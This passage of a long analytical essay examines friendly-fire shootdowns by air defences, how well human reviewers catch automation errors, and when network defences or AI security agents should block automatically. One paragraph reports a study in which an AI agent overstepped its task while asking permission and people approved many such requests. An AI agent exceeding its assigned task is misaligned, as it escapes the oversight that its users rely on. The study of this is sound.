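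The first crew ejected just before the missile struck. The second crew accelerated and watched the second missile's motor burn out before the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. AP (2025) reports instead that the Gettysburg stopped that missile, but the aircrew's account does not mention this. The landing helicopter was close by when the second missile left the ship, and nobody had warned its crew. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the duty officer responsible for the strike group's response did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. During that time, the ship targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

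In a heavily redacted report published in December 2025, the Navy called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). It also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's data. The Navy found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

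The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises teamwork more. It cites too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning subordinates did not challenge a bad decision firmly enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. Its crew had a few printed slides from the briefing for that night's operation, but not the plan for the defending fighters.

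Business Insider, which reviewed the report, says only that fatigue may have played a role in the shootdown. The Navy linked fatigue more firmly to a different accident the following May, when the Truman lost another jet because its badly maintained arresting gear, the cable system that stops landing jets, failed.

### Which causes came from automation?

The table sets the five losses side by side. The entry for the 2003 F/A-18 follows Scharre's account where the official summary is silent.

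| Aircraft | What the sensors provided | What the crew or software took it for | Who decided | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Good track, no IFF reply | Anti-radiation missile | Crew, in self-defence | About a minute |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Possibly a false track | Ballistic missile | Software, once the launchers were ready | Seconds |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Good track, IFF code from another aircraft | F-14 fighter | Captain, on perceived hostile intent | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
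| Flight 752, 2020 | Good height and speed, wrong bearing | Cruise missile | Operator, without the required approval | About 45 seconds |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Good track, unreliable IFF | Anti-ship missile | Captain, in self-defence | A minute or two |

Software may have caused one of the five shoot-downs by releasing a weapon without a specific decision to fire at that target. Automation contributed to the other four earlier, through the information people received.

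Automation made some errors systematic. The Patriot criteria would have put the same label on any friendly jet that flew the same way, at any battery using them, whereas a lookout who misjudges one aircraft may get the next one right. The IFF problem on the Gettysburg also extended beyond that ship. A Navy official told The War Zone that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems was "across the board", and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

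Automation also hid failures. The Tornado's crew thought their transponder was working, the Gettysburg's new shift thought their IFF was working, and the Tor operator's screen looked normal although every bearing on it was wrong. Unlike a gunner who knows that fog is blocking his view, an operator looking at a clear symbol marked "missile" or "unknown" may have no sign that the evidence behind it is missing or out of date.

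Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that automation has turned air-defence operators from active controllers into supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". This fits the Patriot crews well, since the Army had trained them to trust the software. It fits the Vincennes crew less well, because they did not defer to the computer. Rogers would probably have held fire if somebody had read him the correct altitude and explained what it meant. More automation might have helped there, such as a warning when someone reported a descent while the system was recording a climb.

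Other causes have little to do with automation. The crews of the Vincennes, the Gettysburg and the Tor launcher all expected an attack and interpreted an ambiguous aircraft as part of it. Information about friendly or civil flights was available elsewhere but did not reach the person who fired. A subordinate failed to speak up, or a superior failed to intervene.

People also make these mistakes when no computer has labelled the target. In April 1994 two US F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, identified them by eye as Iraqi and shot them down, killing 26 people. Controllers in a US radar plane knew the helicopters were in the area. The Defense Science Board notes that in 2003 a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery because the pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile site. A crewed fighter is also suspected of causing the F-15E losses over Kuwait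 in 2026.

Another case may be the US F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, after what Central Command called incorrect targeting by another US aircraft. Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash* reported Iran's claim that the other aircraft was also an F-16. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that Central Command's preliminary investigation also points to friendly fire.

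Automation looks most responsible for the two Patriot losses, where the crews responded to threats that the software had wrongly identified. It was least responsible for Iran Air 655. Flight 752 and the Gettysburg fall in between, because in both cases faulty equipment misled people who also broke or neglected procedures meant to catch such faults. Instruments were misaligned and messages were lost long before computers, but crews have less time to discover these problems when a missile takes only seconds to launch.

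### The engagements that went right

Inquiries look for the causes of a disaster but seldom examine the engagements in which similar crews, with similar equipment, fired at the right object or held fire. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell which of the faults they list caused the disaster.

The Patriot's automatic procedures contributed to both friendly-fire shootdowns, but crews using the same approach also engaged all nine threatening ballistic missiles, none of which caused any damage. A study of the two shootdowns alone would favour slowing the system down. Whether that is wise depends partly on how many of the nine missiles a slower crew would have missed, which the friendly-fire inquiries were not set up to determine.

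The Truman's ships also shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around the time of the Gettysburg's mistake, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. If there were no other engagements, two of the group's six were wrongful. That is a terrible rate, but it comes from one night that investigators examined because something went wrong. A fair estimate would count every engagement by the more than 30 US warships in the wider campaign.

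The Gettysburg's IFF failed 11 times a day, or nearly 80 times in the week before the shootdown, without the ship hitting a friendly aircraft. Other ships with related software faults did not shoot down their own jets either. The IFF fault may have been necessary for the accident, but it was clearly not enough to cause it. The shift change, the missing flight plans and the belief that everyone had landed deserve at least as much attention, because they are more likely to have been different that night. This conclusion is tentative, since nobody has published how often other crews worked under the same conditions.

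Looking only at disasters also leaves out wrongful engagements that fail. Business Insider reported that in February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea fired at a US Reaper drone by mistake, and that the drone survived only because the ship's radar malfunctioned. A crew that labels a friendly aircraft as hostile and then decides not to shoot may leave no public trace. Central Command's first announcement about the Gettysburg mentioned only the jet the ship shot down. The public learned officially about the other two jets a year later, because the loss of the first had led to an investigation.

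## Does a human check prevent wrongful engagements?

A human decision does not by itself prevent a wrongful engagement. People decided to fire on the Tornado, Iran Air 655, flight 752 and the F/A-18 over the Red Sea. A person who reviews a machine's recommendations has error rates of their own, so the value of the check depends on how many wrong recommendations they reject and how many correct ones they reject by mistake.

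### The reviewer as a second detector

Suppose software recommends 100 engagements, of which 10 are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 20 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of the right ones. On average, the reviewer stops 2 wrongful engagements, lets 8 through and cancels 4.5 correct ones. About 94 recommendations go ahead, and the share that are wrong falls only from 10 to 8.6 per cent.

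| Reviewer | Wrong ones approved | Right ones approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Rejects 20% of wrong, 5% of right | 8 | 85.5 | 8.6% |
| Two such reviewers, if both must approve and their errors are independent | 6.4 | 81.2 | 7.3% |
| Rejects 20% of everything at random | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| Rejects 80% of wrong, 5% of right | 2 | 85.5 | 2.3% |

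A weak check can do more harm than good. The single weak reviewer prevents 2 wrongful engagements but wrongly holds fire on 4.5 real targets, which is worthwhile only if a wrongful engagement is more than 2.25 times as bad as wrongly holding fire. A second reviewer of the same quality adds little, or nothing if both look at the same screen and make the same mistakes.

The number of refusals is also a poor measure of how well a check works. The reviewer who rejects at random refuses most often, 20 times in 100, and achieves nothing. To find out how good its reviewers are, an organisation has to give them some recommendations it knows to be wrong and count how many they reject.

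To do much better than the weak reviewer in the table, a reviewer needs independent information, enough time, training in how the system fails, and the authority to refuse. Someone who sees only the software's label cannot tell that it is wrong. Hawley puts the decision time in the Tornado case at less than ten seconds, although the jet was about a minute's flight from the battery. The authority to refuse does little good if reviewers expect punishment for holding fire. Bode and Watts propose a similar list for air defence operators, who must understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's choice and abort an attack.

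### How Patriot crews learned to trust the system

Patriot crews in 2003 had few of these things. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Army researchers to explain what he called the operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". Hawley, an engineering psychologist, and his colleagues read the inquiry documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

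Hawley traces the problem to what he calls "undisciplined automation". Patriot's designers automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators. They paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. Over 25 years of upgrades, the crew's job changed from operating a weapon to supervising one, but the Army kept training and staffing for the old job.

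Other failures made this worse. The Army left the software's known misclassification problems out of training and operating procedures. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 also encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of rote drills, so crews who had mastered them believed they were ready for combat. The Army also often put inexperienced soldiers in the key positions. Its own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

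Hawley had given much the same warning in an unpublished paper in 1992. The earlier warning matters because an explanation written after an accident can make the accident look inevitable, and these crews also shot down nine real missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) reports that a technical specialist on the Army's inquiry told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is good evidence that he understood the weakness, but not that he knew how often it would cause a shootdown. He says his field is good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make with automation, but very weak at predicting their number or timing.

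#### The remedy

Hawley's team recommended that the Army redesign Patriot's controls and chain of command so that soldiers really make the decision to fire, and that it develop much more expert crews.

The Army tried the first idea in a 2006 test of new software. Previously, two people in a van had conducted each battery's engagements. A new Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, modelled on the control room of an Aegis cruiser, was meant to give a larger team a better view of the airspace. A control room of that kind had not prevented the shootdown of Iran Air 655, so the new centre's value depended heavily on its team, which was poorly prepared. Hawley reports that the unit completed its training events without reaching the required performance, and that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The poor training also made it hard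 to judge whether the new centre helped.

By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system is not always right. It had added oversight of decisions to fire, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and begun teaching operators how to question a classification. But Hawley found that courses were not substantially longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. The same errors occurred again when tests departed from the script.

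The most drastic change took the firing decision away from Patriot units. After the second shootdown in 2003, the US Air Force barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence, and a similar restriction was still in force in 2017. This gives the decision to people with a wider view of the airspace, but a ballistic missile may arrive before they answer. No more missiles came during the 2003 invasion, so it did not show how much harm the delay could do.

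### Trusting too much and too little

Psychologists use "misuse" for relying on automation when it is wrong, and "disuse" for ignoring it when it is right. Automation bias is a form of misuse. Training cannot simply aim for less trust, because a crew that distrusts everything will reject real threats.

Early experiments found that people rely on automation too much or too little for different reasons. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which people who relied heavily on automation paid less attention to information that contradicted it. Frequent false alarms had the opposite effect, known as "cry wolf". In a simulated drone task, people responded more slowly and less accurately to alerts from a system that often raised false ones. In another experiment, an aid missed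 20 per cent of targets and raised false alarms 40 per cent of the time. When its mistakes were on easy targets, people trusted and used it less, even if it was perfect on the hard ones. This is a serious problem for a reviewer, who most needs help with the hard cases.

Making the software more accurate does not solve the problem of misuse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If software errs once in 1,000 recommendations and an operator sees 20 a day, the operator will meet an error about once every 50 days. On nearly all the other days, checking carefully will seem pointless. Wrongful engagements may still fall because the software makes fewer errors, but the operator will probably catch a smaller share of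 those errors.

#### Advice from a random robot

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to AI advice they cannot check. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been an enemy or a civilian. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

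Two experiments, one in a laboratory with 135 people and one online with 423, tested how participants responded when a robot disagreed with their identification. The robot told them it could make mistakes, and the researchers reminded them that errors could kill children. Participants still reversed their identification in 58 per cent of disagreements in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. When the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell from about 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online.

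These participants were students and members of the public, and the task did not resemble real military targeting. Their average confidence in their own answers was only about 55 per cent, so it was reasonable to consider a second opinion. Their mistake was to give so much weight to an adviser with no record of being right. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might do better if they had to deliberate before seeing the AI's advice. But the participants had already chosen an answer before seeing it, and most still deferred to the AI. Forming a view first is probably not enough if the reviewer has no evidence to re-examine when the machine disagrees.

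#### Cadets and the public

Two related experiments gave people something to check. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, each person had ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still being tested. Participants could change their answer after receiving the advice, which was randomly right or wrong.

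People who knew least about AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among those with moderate knowledge and experience, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, the switching rate measures automation bias only indirectly, because it also includes people who correctly changed a wrong answer.

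Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their errors with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. They used the easier rounds, in which the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

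The cadets also took account of how well tested the adviser was, as an army should want a reviewer to do. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still being tested. The description made almost no difference to the comparison group.

It is less clear that military training produced the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets got 77 per cent correct in practice, while the public got 52 per cent, about what guessing would give, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend an answer. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but they could not rule out every other difference between the groups, and the cadets took the test three years after the public.

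The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This probably overstates their distrust. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include rounds where the person had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

People followed bad advice far less often here than in the robot experiments. The studies differ in many ways, including how they count errors, but the result fits the idea that independent evidence matters. Participants who doubted the AI could look at the wing again, while those in the robot experiments had only a fading memory to rely on.

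#### Sailors after a night without sleep

In the experiment closest to real work, Smith and colleagues had 36 trained military personnel search sonar images of the seabed for possible threats, in four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. In three sessions, software circled possible targets and the participants accepted or rejected each one. As in the real system, some of the circles were wrong.

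Rested participants accepted 27 per cent of the false cues and rejected 22 per cent of the valid ones. A reviewer with those rates, given the 100 recommendations in the first example, would let through about 3 of the 10 wrong ones. That is a big improvement on 8, but the reviewer would also reject almost 20 of the 90 right ones. The rested participants found 79 per cent of the targets both with and without the software.

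Fatigue had a limited effect on accuracy. By the next morning, the participants accepted 23 per cent of the false cues and rejected 19 per cent of the valid ones, but still found 78 per cent of the targets. They had more practice by then, which may have hidden some of the harm from tiredness. Nobody worked without the software overnight, so the experiment cannot show that the software protected them from fatigue.

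The participants did become worse at judging their own work. On a five-point scale, their average confidence in their false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5, while their confidence in correct detections hardly changed. An operator's stated confidence would therefore be a less reliable basis for a commander's decision to act at the end of a night shift than at the start. The participants also trusted the software less, although its performance stayed the same.

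### The dispute over Lavender

The human review of targets chosen by Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, would be an extreme example of a weak check if reports of its use in Gaza are accurate. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 anonymously in 2024 that the system had a 10 per cent error rate and that reviewers spent 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

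If that is accurate, the check could remove very few errors, because a man whom the software had wrongly marked as a militant would pass it. If nine in ten of the wrongly marked people were men, the check would stop only 1 error in 10, even if every officer performed it perfectly. More time would not have helped much unless the officers used it to look at other evidence about the person.

Israel's military disputes this account. It denies using AI to identify militants and says its analysts examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the initial claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, based on later reporting by the Washington Post. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

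No public record shows how long individual reviews took or what the officers checked. The two criticisms point to different remedies. If officers approved names without examining them, the reviews needed more time and better evidence. If commanders accepted too much doubt, even careful officers who followed the rules would have approved too many wrong targets, and the commanders needed to set a stricter threshold.

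### Approval and veto

If the operator does not respond, Patriot holds fire in the mode that requires approval for each shot but fires in automatic mode.

A reviewer who says nothing may agree, or may be busy, confused, asleep or cut off by a broken radio. Suppose the software again makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong. The reviewer answers in time in only 60 per cent of cases, and in those cases rejects 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of the right ones.

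| | Wrongful engagements | Real targets engaged | Real targets not engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval needed before firing | 1.2 | 51.3 | 38.7 |
| Fires unless vetoed | 5.2 | 87.3 | 2.7 |

The two systems give different results only when the reviewer doesn't answer in time. In those cases, the veto system engages 36 more real targets than the approval system and makes 4 more wrongful engagements. Because the software's recommendation is 90 per cent likely to be right in these cases, the expected-cost rule favours the veto system unless a wrongful engagement is more than nine times as bad as wrongly holding fire. The same rule would favour the approval system in conditions like those over Iraq in 2003, where most alarms could easily have been false.

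Approval and veto systems might lead to different decisions in practice. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame others less for harm caused by inaction than by action. An unsure operator who prefers to do nothing will hold fire under an approval system but let the weapon fire under a veto system. The aircraft-identification experiments do not measure failures to stop a wrong engagement, since participants always had to respond to a recommendation and never had to interrupt an action already under way.

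A veto also requires the person to notice the problem, decide and reach the control before the countdown ends. On the Gettysburg, "command by negation" worked as a veto, and if no one objected, that counted as consent.

An approval rule can fail if the weapon can fire without approval. The Tor operator who shot down flight 752 had orders to hold fire if he got no answer, but his launcher could fire anyway. A lock that needed a code from headquarters would have stopped him from firing without an answer, but it would also have left the launcher unable to fire at a real missile whenever the radio failed.

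Operators can also give consent without meaning to. After the Tornado was lost, Patriot commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they kept the launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Hawley says that, as a result, an officer's routine order to ready the launchers, which he meant only as preparation, allowed the system to fire and led to the loss of the F/A-18. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered that unfair, since the crew had done what the Army had trained them to do.

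### The case against relying on people

Critics of human checks can point to all of this evidence. People accept wrong advice, reject right advice, lose track of their own reliability when tired, and become inattentive when nothing happens for hours. Vane described the air-defence operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Human crews shot down two airliners, killing 466 people. The Vincennes crew fired while their computer held the airliner's correct altitude.

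Human review is also slow. If 40 missiles arrive within a minute and a reviewer needs ten seconds for each, only 6 get reviewed. If the weapon needs approval to fire, the other 34 get through unopposed. If it fires unless someone vetoes the engagement, it engages them without review. Even Hawley, who spent decades warning about Patriot's automatic mode, accepts that a mass missile attack requires a high level of automation. In such an attack, an operator who insists on checking each track could do more harm than one who trusts the machine.

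Defenders of human control reply that these failures call for better checks and narrower tasks. People are likely to fail when asked to watch a screen for hours and overrule a computer within seconds. They may be good at deciding, before an attack, whether the sky is clear enough to switch on automatic mode. During an attack, they can provide information the software lacks, such as whether a friendly jet is about to land. Neither task requires them to repeat the software's analysis faster than the software did.

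This reply is convincing when the person checking has time and a separate source of information. The cadets' results suggest that suitable people can learn to question a machine without rejecting everything it recommends. The reply is weaker for supervision at high speed. Hawley himself came to doubt that any amount of training would be adequate for that job, and Bode and Watts warn that training is necessary but not a complete solution.

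Deciding more in advance does not always make people more careful later, either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this in civilian software, where an AI agent asked people for permission before acting. Participants approved 40 per cent (96 of 238) of the requests in which the agent was overstepping its task. Another group, who had first written their own rules for what the agent could do, approved 67 per cent. The result is exploratory and no lives were at risk, but it suggests that people who have set the rules may relax and leave the rest to the system.

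Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. A commander should also treat the weapon as fully automated when deciding where to switch it on if reviewers have only ten seconds and no information beyond the software's label. The number of wrongful engagements will then depend almost entirely on the software's error rate and what else is in the sky.

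## When should network defences block automatically?

Network defenders have as little time to check alarms as air-defence crews, but they can undo most of their mistakes. This makes automatic action easier to justify, depending on the action. An intrusion detection system only raises an alert, so a false one wastes somebody's time. Other systems act on detections automatically, and their mistakes affect different people.

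| Automatic action | What it stops | Who suffers if the detection is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address | Traffic from one source | Everyone who shares the address |
| Isolate a machine | Nearly all of its connections | Its user, or everyone who relies on it if it is a server |
| Disable an account | One person's access to every system | The account's owner |
| Quarantine a file | Any program that needs the file | Everyone who runs that program |

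Evidence that justifies blocking an unknown outside address for an hour may not justify isolating a hospital's records server, because the block usually harms nobody, while isolating the server could harm patients.

### Twenty records in a million

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies Bayes' rule to a small office with a couple of dozen users. The office's computers write a million audit records of user and program activity a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so 20 of the million records come from an intruder.

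Suppose a detector catches all 20 intrusion records and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records. It raises about 10 false alarms, so about 67 per cent of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70 per cent of the intrusion records, that share falls to about 58 per cent. If it catches them all but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless records, the share falls to 2 per cent.

Axelsson doubted that some kinds of detector could reach such low error rates. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers write more records but don't attract proportionally more intruders. Research on industrial plants suggested to him that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

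Low precision matters in automatic blocking only because wrongful blocks do harm, since a program won't start ignoring alarms after many false ones. When 2 per cent of alarms are real, the expected-cost rule favours blocking if a missed intrusion is more than 50 times as bad as a wrongful block. That ratio is plausible for a short block on an outside address, but not for disabling an account. Axelsson groups the records into events of ten, which gives 100 false alarms a day at the higher error rate. If each one disabled an account, everyone in the office would lose access about four times a day.

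The calculation treats each alarm separately, but a defender can do better by combining alarms. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1 harmless record in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will flag only 1 harmless record in a million. If both also catch every intrusion, 95 per cent of their joint alarms are real. Roelofs et al. (2024) combined weak signals in a company with more than 50,000 employees and detected all 592 attacks with only two false positives. But waiting for more signals delays the response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats this as a choice of how long to wait, since acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

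### What analysts call a false positive

In large organisations, analysts in security operations centres decide which alarms are real. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often produce false positives.

The 99 per cent in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, and it doesn't mean that the tools were nearly always wrong. Analysts distinguish a false alarm, where no security event took place, from a "benign trigger", where the tool correctly detected what it was set to detect but the cause was legitimate. For example, one centre had a customer that sold furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command that attackers use to delete data.

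An analyst needs to know what the customer sells to recognise when harmless traffic has triggered an alert. Examining the traffic more closely does not settle the question, just as studying a radar screen more closely does not show whether a jet is friendly.

Alahmadi and colleagues report that most centres avoid automatic actions that could disrupt business, because they don't trust the alarms. The study recruited participants through professional contacts, so its results are better evidence of how analysts think than of how often tools are wrong. Avoiding automatic actions can let an attack succeed. In 2013 thieves put software on the network of Target, a US retailer, to steal customers' card details. Target's new $1.6 million detection system found the software and could have deleted it automatically, but staff had disabled that function. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis,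 where nobody acted on it. The case is memorable because the damage was so visible, but nobody knows how many legitimate files the same function would have deleted.

### An automatic blocker at work

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, provide a larger measurement, from a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. They sorted 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022:

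- **Successful attacks:** 0.01 per cent
- **Failed attempts:** 27 per cent
- **Benign triggers:** 49 per cent
- **Unknown:** 24 per cent

Whether these alerts were mostly false depends on what they are used for. Almost none revealed a successful break-in, but more than a quarter came from attempted break-ins, which an automatic blocker should also stop.

The centre's automatic blocker handled 45 per cent of the alerts on its own. Yang and colleagues later identified nearly two in five of those alerts as benign. They counted the rest as attack attempts because the blocker had flagged them, so at most 61 per cent of its actions were correct. The true figure is somewhat lower, because the most persistent source they counted as an attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a staff member had set up to test the blocker. Many of these mistakes may have done little harm. Some involved scans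 by outside security firms, which can ask the centre to lift a block.

Even with the blocker, a team of nine was left with about 13,800 alerts a day, or more than 1,500 each. That workload delayed the response to an intrusion one night in November 2021. An intruder entered a database server at 3:42 a.m., and the first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning outside computers. Over the next three and a half hours, the server set off 1,100 alerts. The blocker stopped the intruder from scanning other machines inside the centre, but nobody cut off the server until an analyst noticed at 7:11.

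An automatic rule that isolated any machine with so many alerts would probably have ended the attack within minutes. The rule would not have stopped every attack, because network alerts did not reveal four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. In all four, the intruder had taken over a legitimate user's account.

### The case for machine speed

Some intruders now move faster than any analyst can. The security company CrowdStrike has recorded an intruder spreading from the first machine to others in 51 seconds, according to Tom's Hardware Italia's *10.000 alert al giorno*. TechRadar's *Security at machine speed* reports that demonstrators at a 2026 security conference used AI to go from first access to full control of a network in under a minute. In November, Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* warned that AI was also helping attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster.

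The number of alerts is another reason to automate. Tom's Hardware Italia reports that each centre receives an average of 10,000 alerts a day, and that analysing an alert properly takes at least 20 minutes. Analysing them all would take more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

The speed figures are extremes. The 51 seconds is a record, conference demonstrations are rehearsed, and the TechRadar article's writer runs a security company. The figures show that some attacks leave no time for a human decision, but not how many. In the Illinois data, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 a.m. Automatic isolation would therefore help overnight even against intruders who work slowly, a benefit that may apply more widely than stopping the fastest attacks.

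Even during a fast attack, automatic action is justified only when its expected cost is lower than that of waiting for an analyst. Suppose a detection is 90 per cent likely to be real, an analyst would need an hour to check it, and a real intruder would do $5,000 of damage in that time. Waiting has an expected cost of $4,500. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200, isolating it immediately has an expected cost of only $20. But if the machine runs a factory and wrongly isolating it costs $100,000, the expected cost is $10,000, so it is better to wait. If the intruder could do $50,000 of damage in that hour, automatic isolation would be cheaper for the factory too.

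### What current products do

Microsoft's Defender security software can block an address, isolate a machine or suspend an account without human approval. Isolation is temporary, and an operator can end it early. The isolated machine stays connected to the services needed to investigate it. Defender can also make every other protected machine refuse to communicate with the suspect one. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* says this works even if the suspect machine has no Defender software.

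Microsoft says isolation takes seconds and happens only above a confidence threshold "maintained at 99% precision". If so, about one isolation in 100 is wrong. But this is the company's own figure, and trackr.live points out that it describes a threshold, not a measured error rate in use. Precision can also be lower for one customer than the average across all customers. If 990 of 1,000 isolations are correct, one of the other ten might still happen at a company that nobody has attacked, where every isolation is wrong.

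Blackpoint Cyber, a US security company, released an AI agent in July 2026 that acts on its own against intruders in Microsoft and Google accounts. The company says the agent contains them in less than two minutes on average and in as little as 21 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks* (2026). The announcement gives no rate of wrongful lockouts. Two minutes is longer than CrowdStrike's 51 seconds, so the agent would sometimes be too late to stop an intruder from spreading.

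Google's agents mainly investigate. SC Media's *The agentic SOC* says they can cut a half-hour investigation to a minute. It describes containment as the next step, with people still making the high-impact decisions.

### How often AI agents are wrong

Independent tests have measured how well AI sorts alerts, which is easier than deciding whether to isolate a machine. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised all 50 real attacks but mistook 4 of 50 false alerts for real ones. On another set of 35 alerts, OpenAI's GPT-5 made one mistake, dismissing one of only five real attacks.

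For comparison, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees real alarms from their own security operations centre. The employees decided correctly in 83 per cent of cases but could seldom justify their decisions properly. The alarms differed from those in the AI tests, so the scores do not show that AI is better.

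Half the alerts in Claude's test were real. If only 1 in 1,000 were real, Claude's error rate of 4 in 50 would produce about 80 false alarms for each real alert.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave agents the harder task of searching the network's records for evidence about a single alert before dismissing it or passing it to an analyst. The 1,247 alerts came from a recorded four-day attack scenario, and 225 were related to the attack. Five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, missed between 40 and 70 per cent of these 225.

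One cause was that the agents treated an empty search as evidence that the activity was harmless. When their searches found no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88 per cent of the attack alerts. Asking an agent to review its own work made the results worse. In one design, self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong. The agent, like a second human reviewer looking at the same screen, had little new evidence.

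Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among three agents. The first collects evidence and commits to a verdict, the second challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and the third decides or asks for more evidence. The system requires a stronger case to dismiss an alert than the original designs did. It missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts and wrongly passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. A much smaller model did almost as well with the same method, so the improvement did not depend on a powerful model.

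If 1 alert in 1,000 were real, these rates would still give about 12 false alarms for each true one. An analyst reading the results can tolerate that, but it would be a poor basis for disabling accounts automatically. Nearly all the attack alerts came from scans of websites, so the test gives little evidence about attacks that use stolen passwords. Newer models may do better, but none of these tests measures how often an agent isolates the wrong machine in a working company.

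### McAfee, April 2010

On 21 April 2010 McAfee, an antivirus company, sent a routine update to its virus descriptions. The new descriptions matched svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run its basic services, on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, according to US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010). The antivirus software quarantined the file, and computers crashed or restarted repeatedly.

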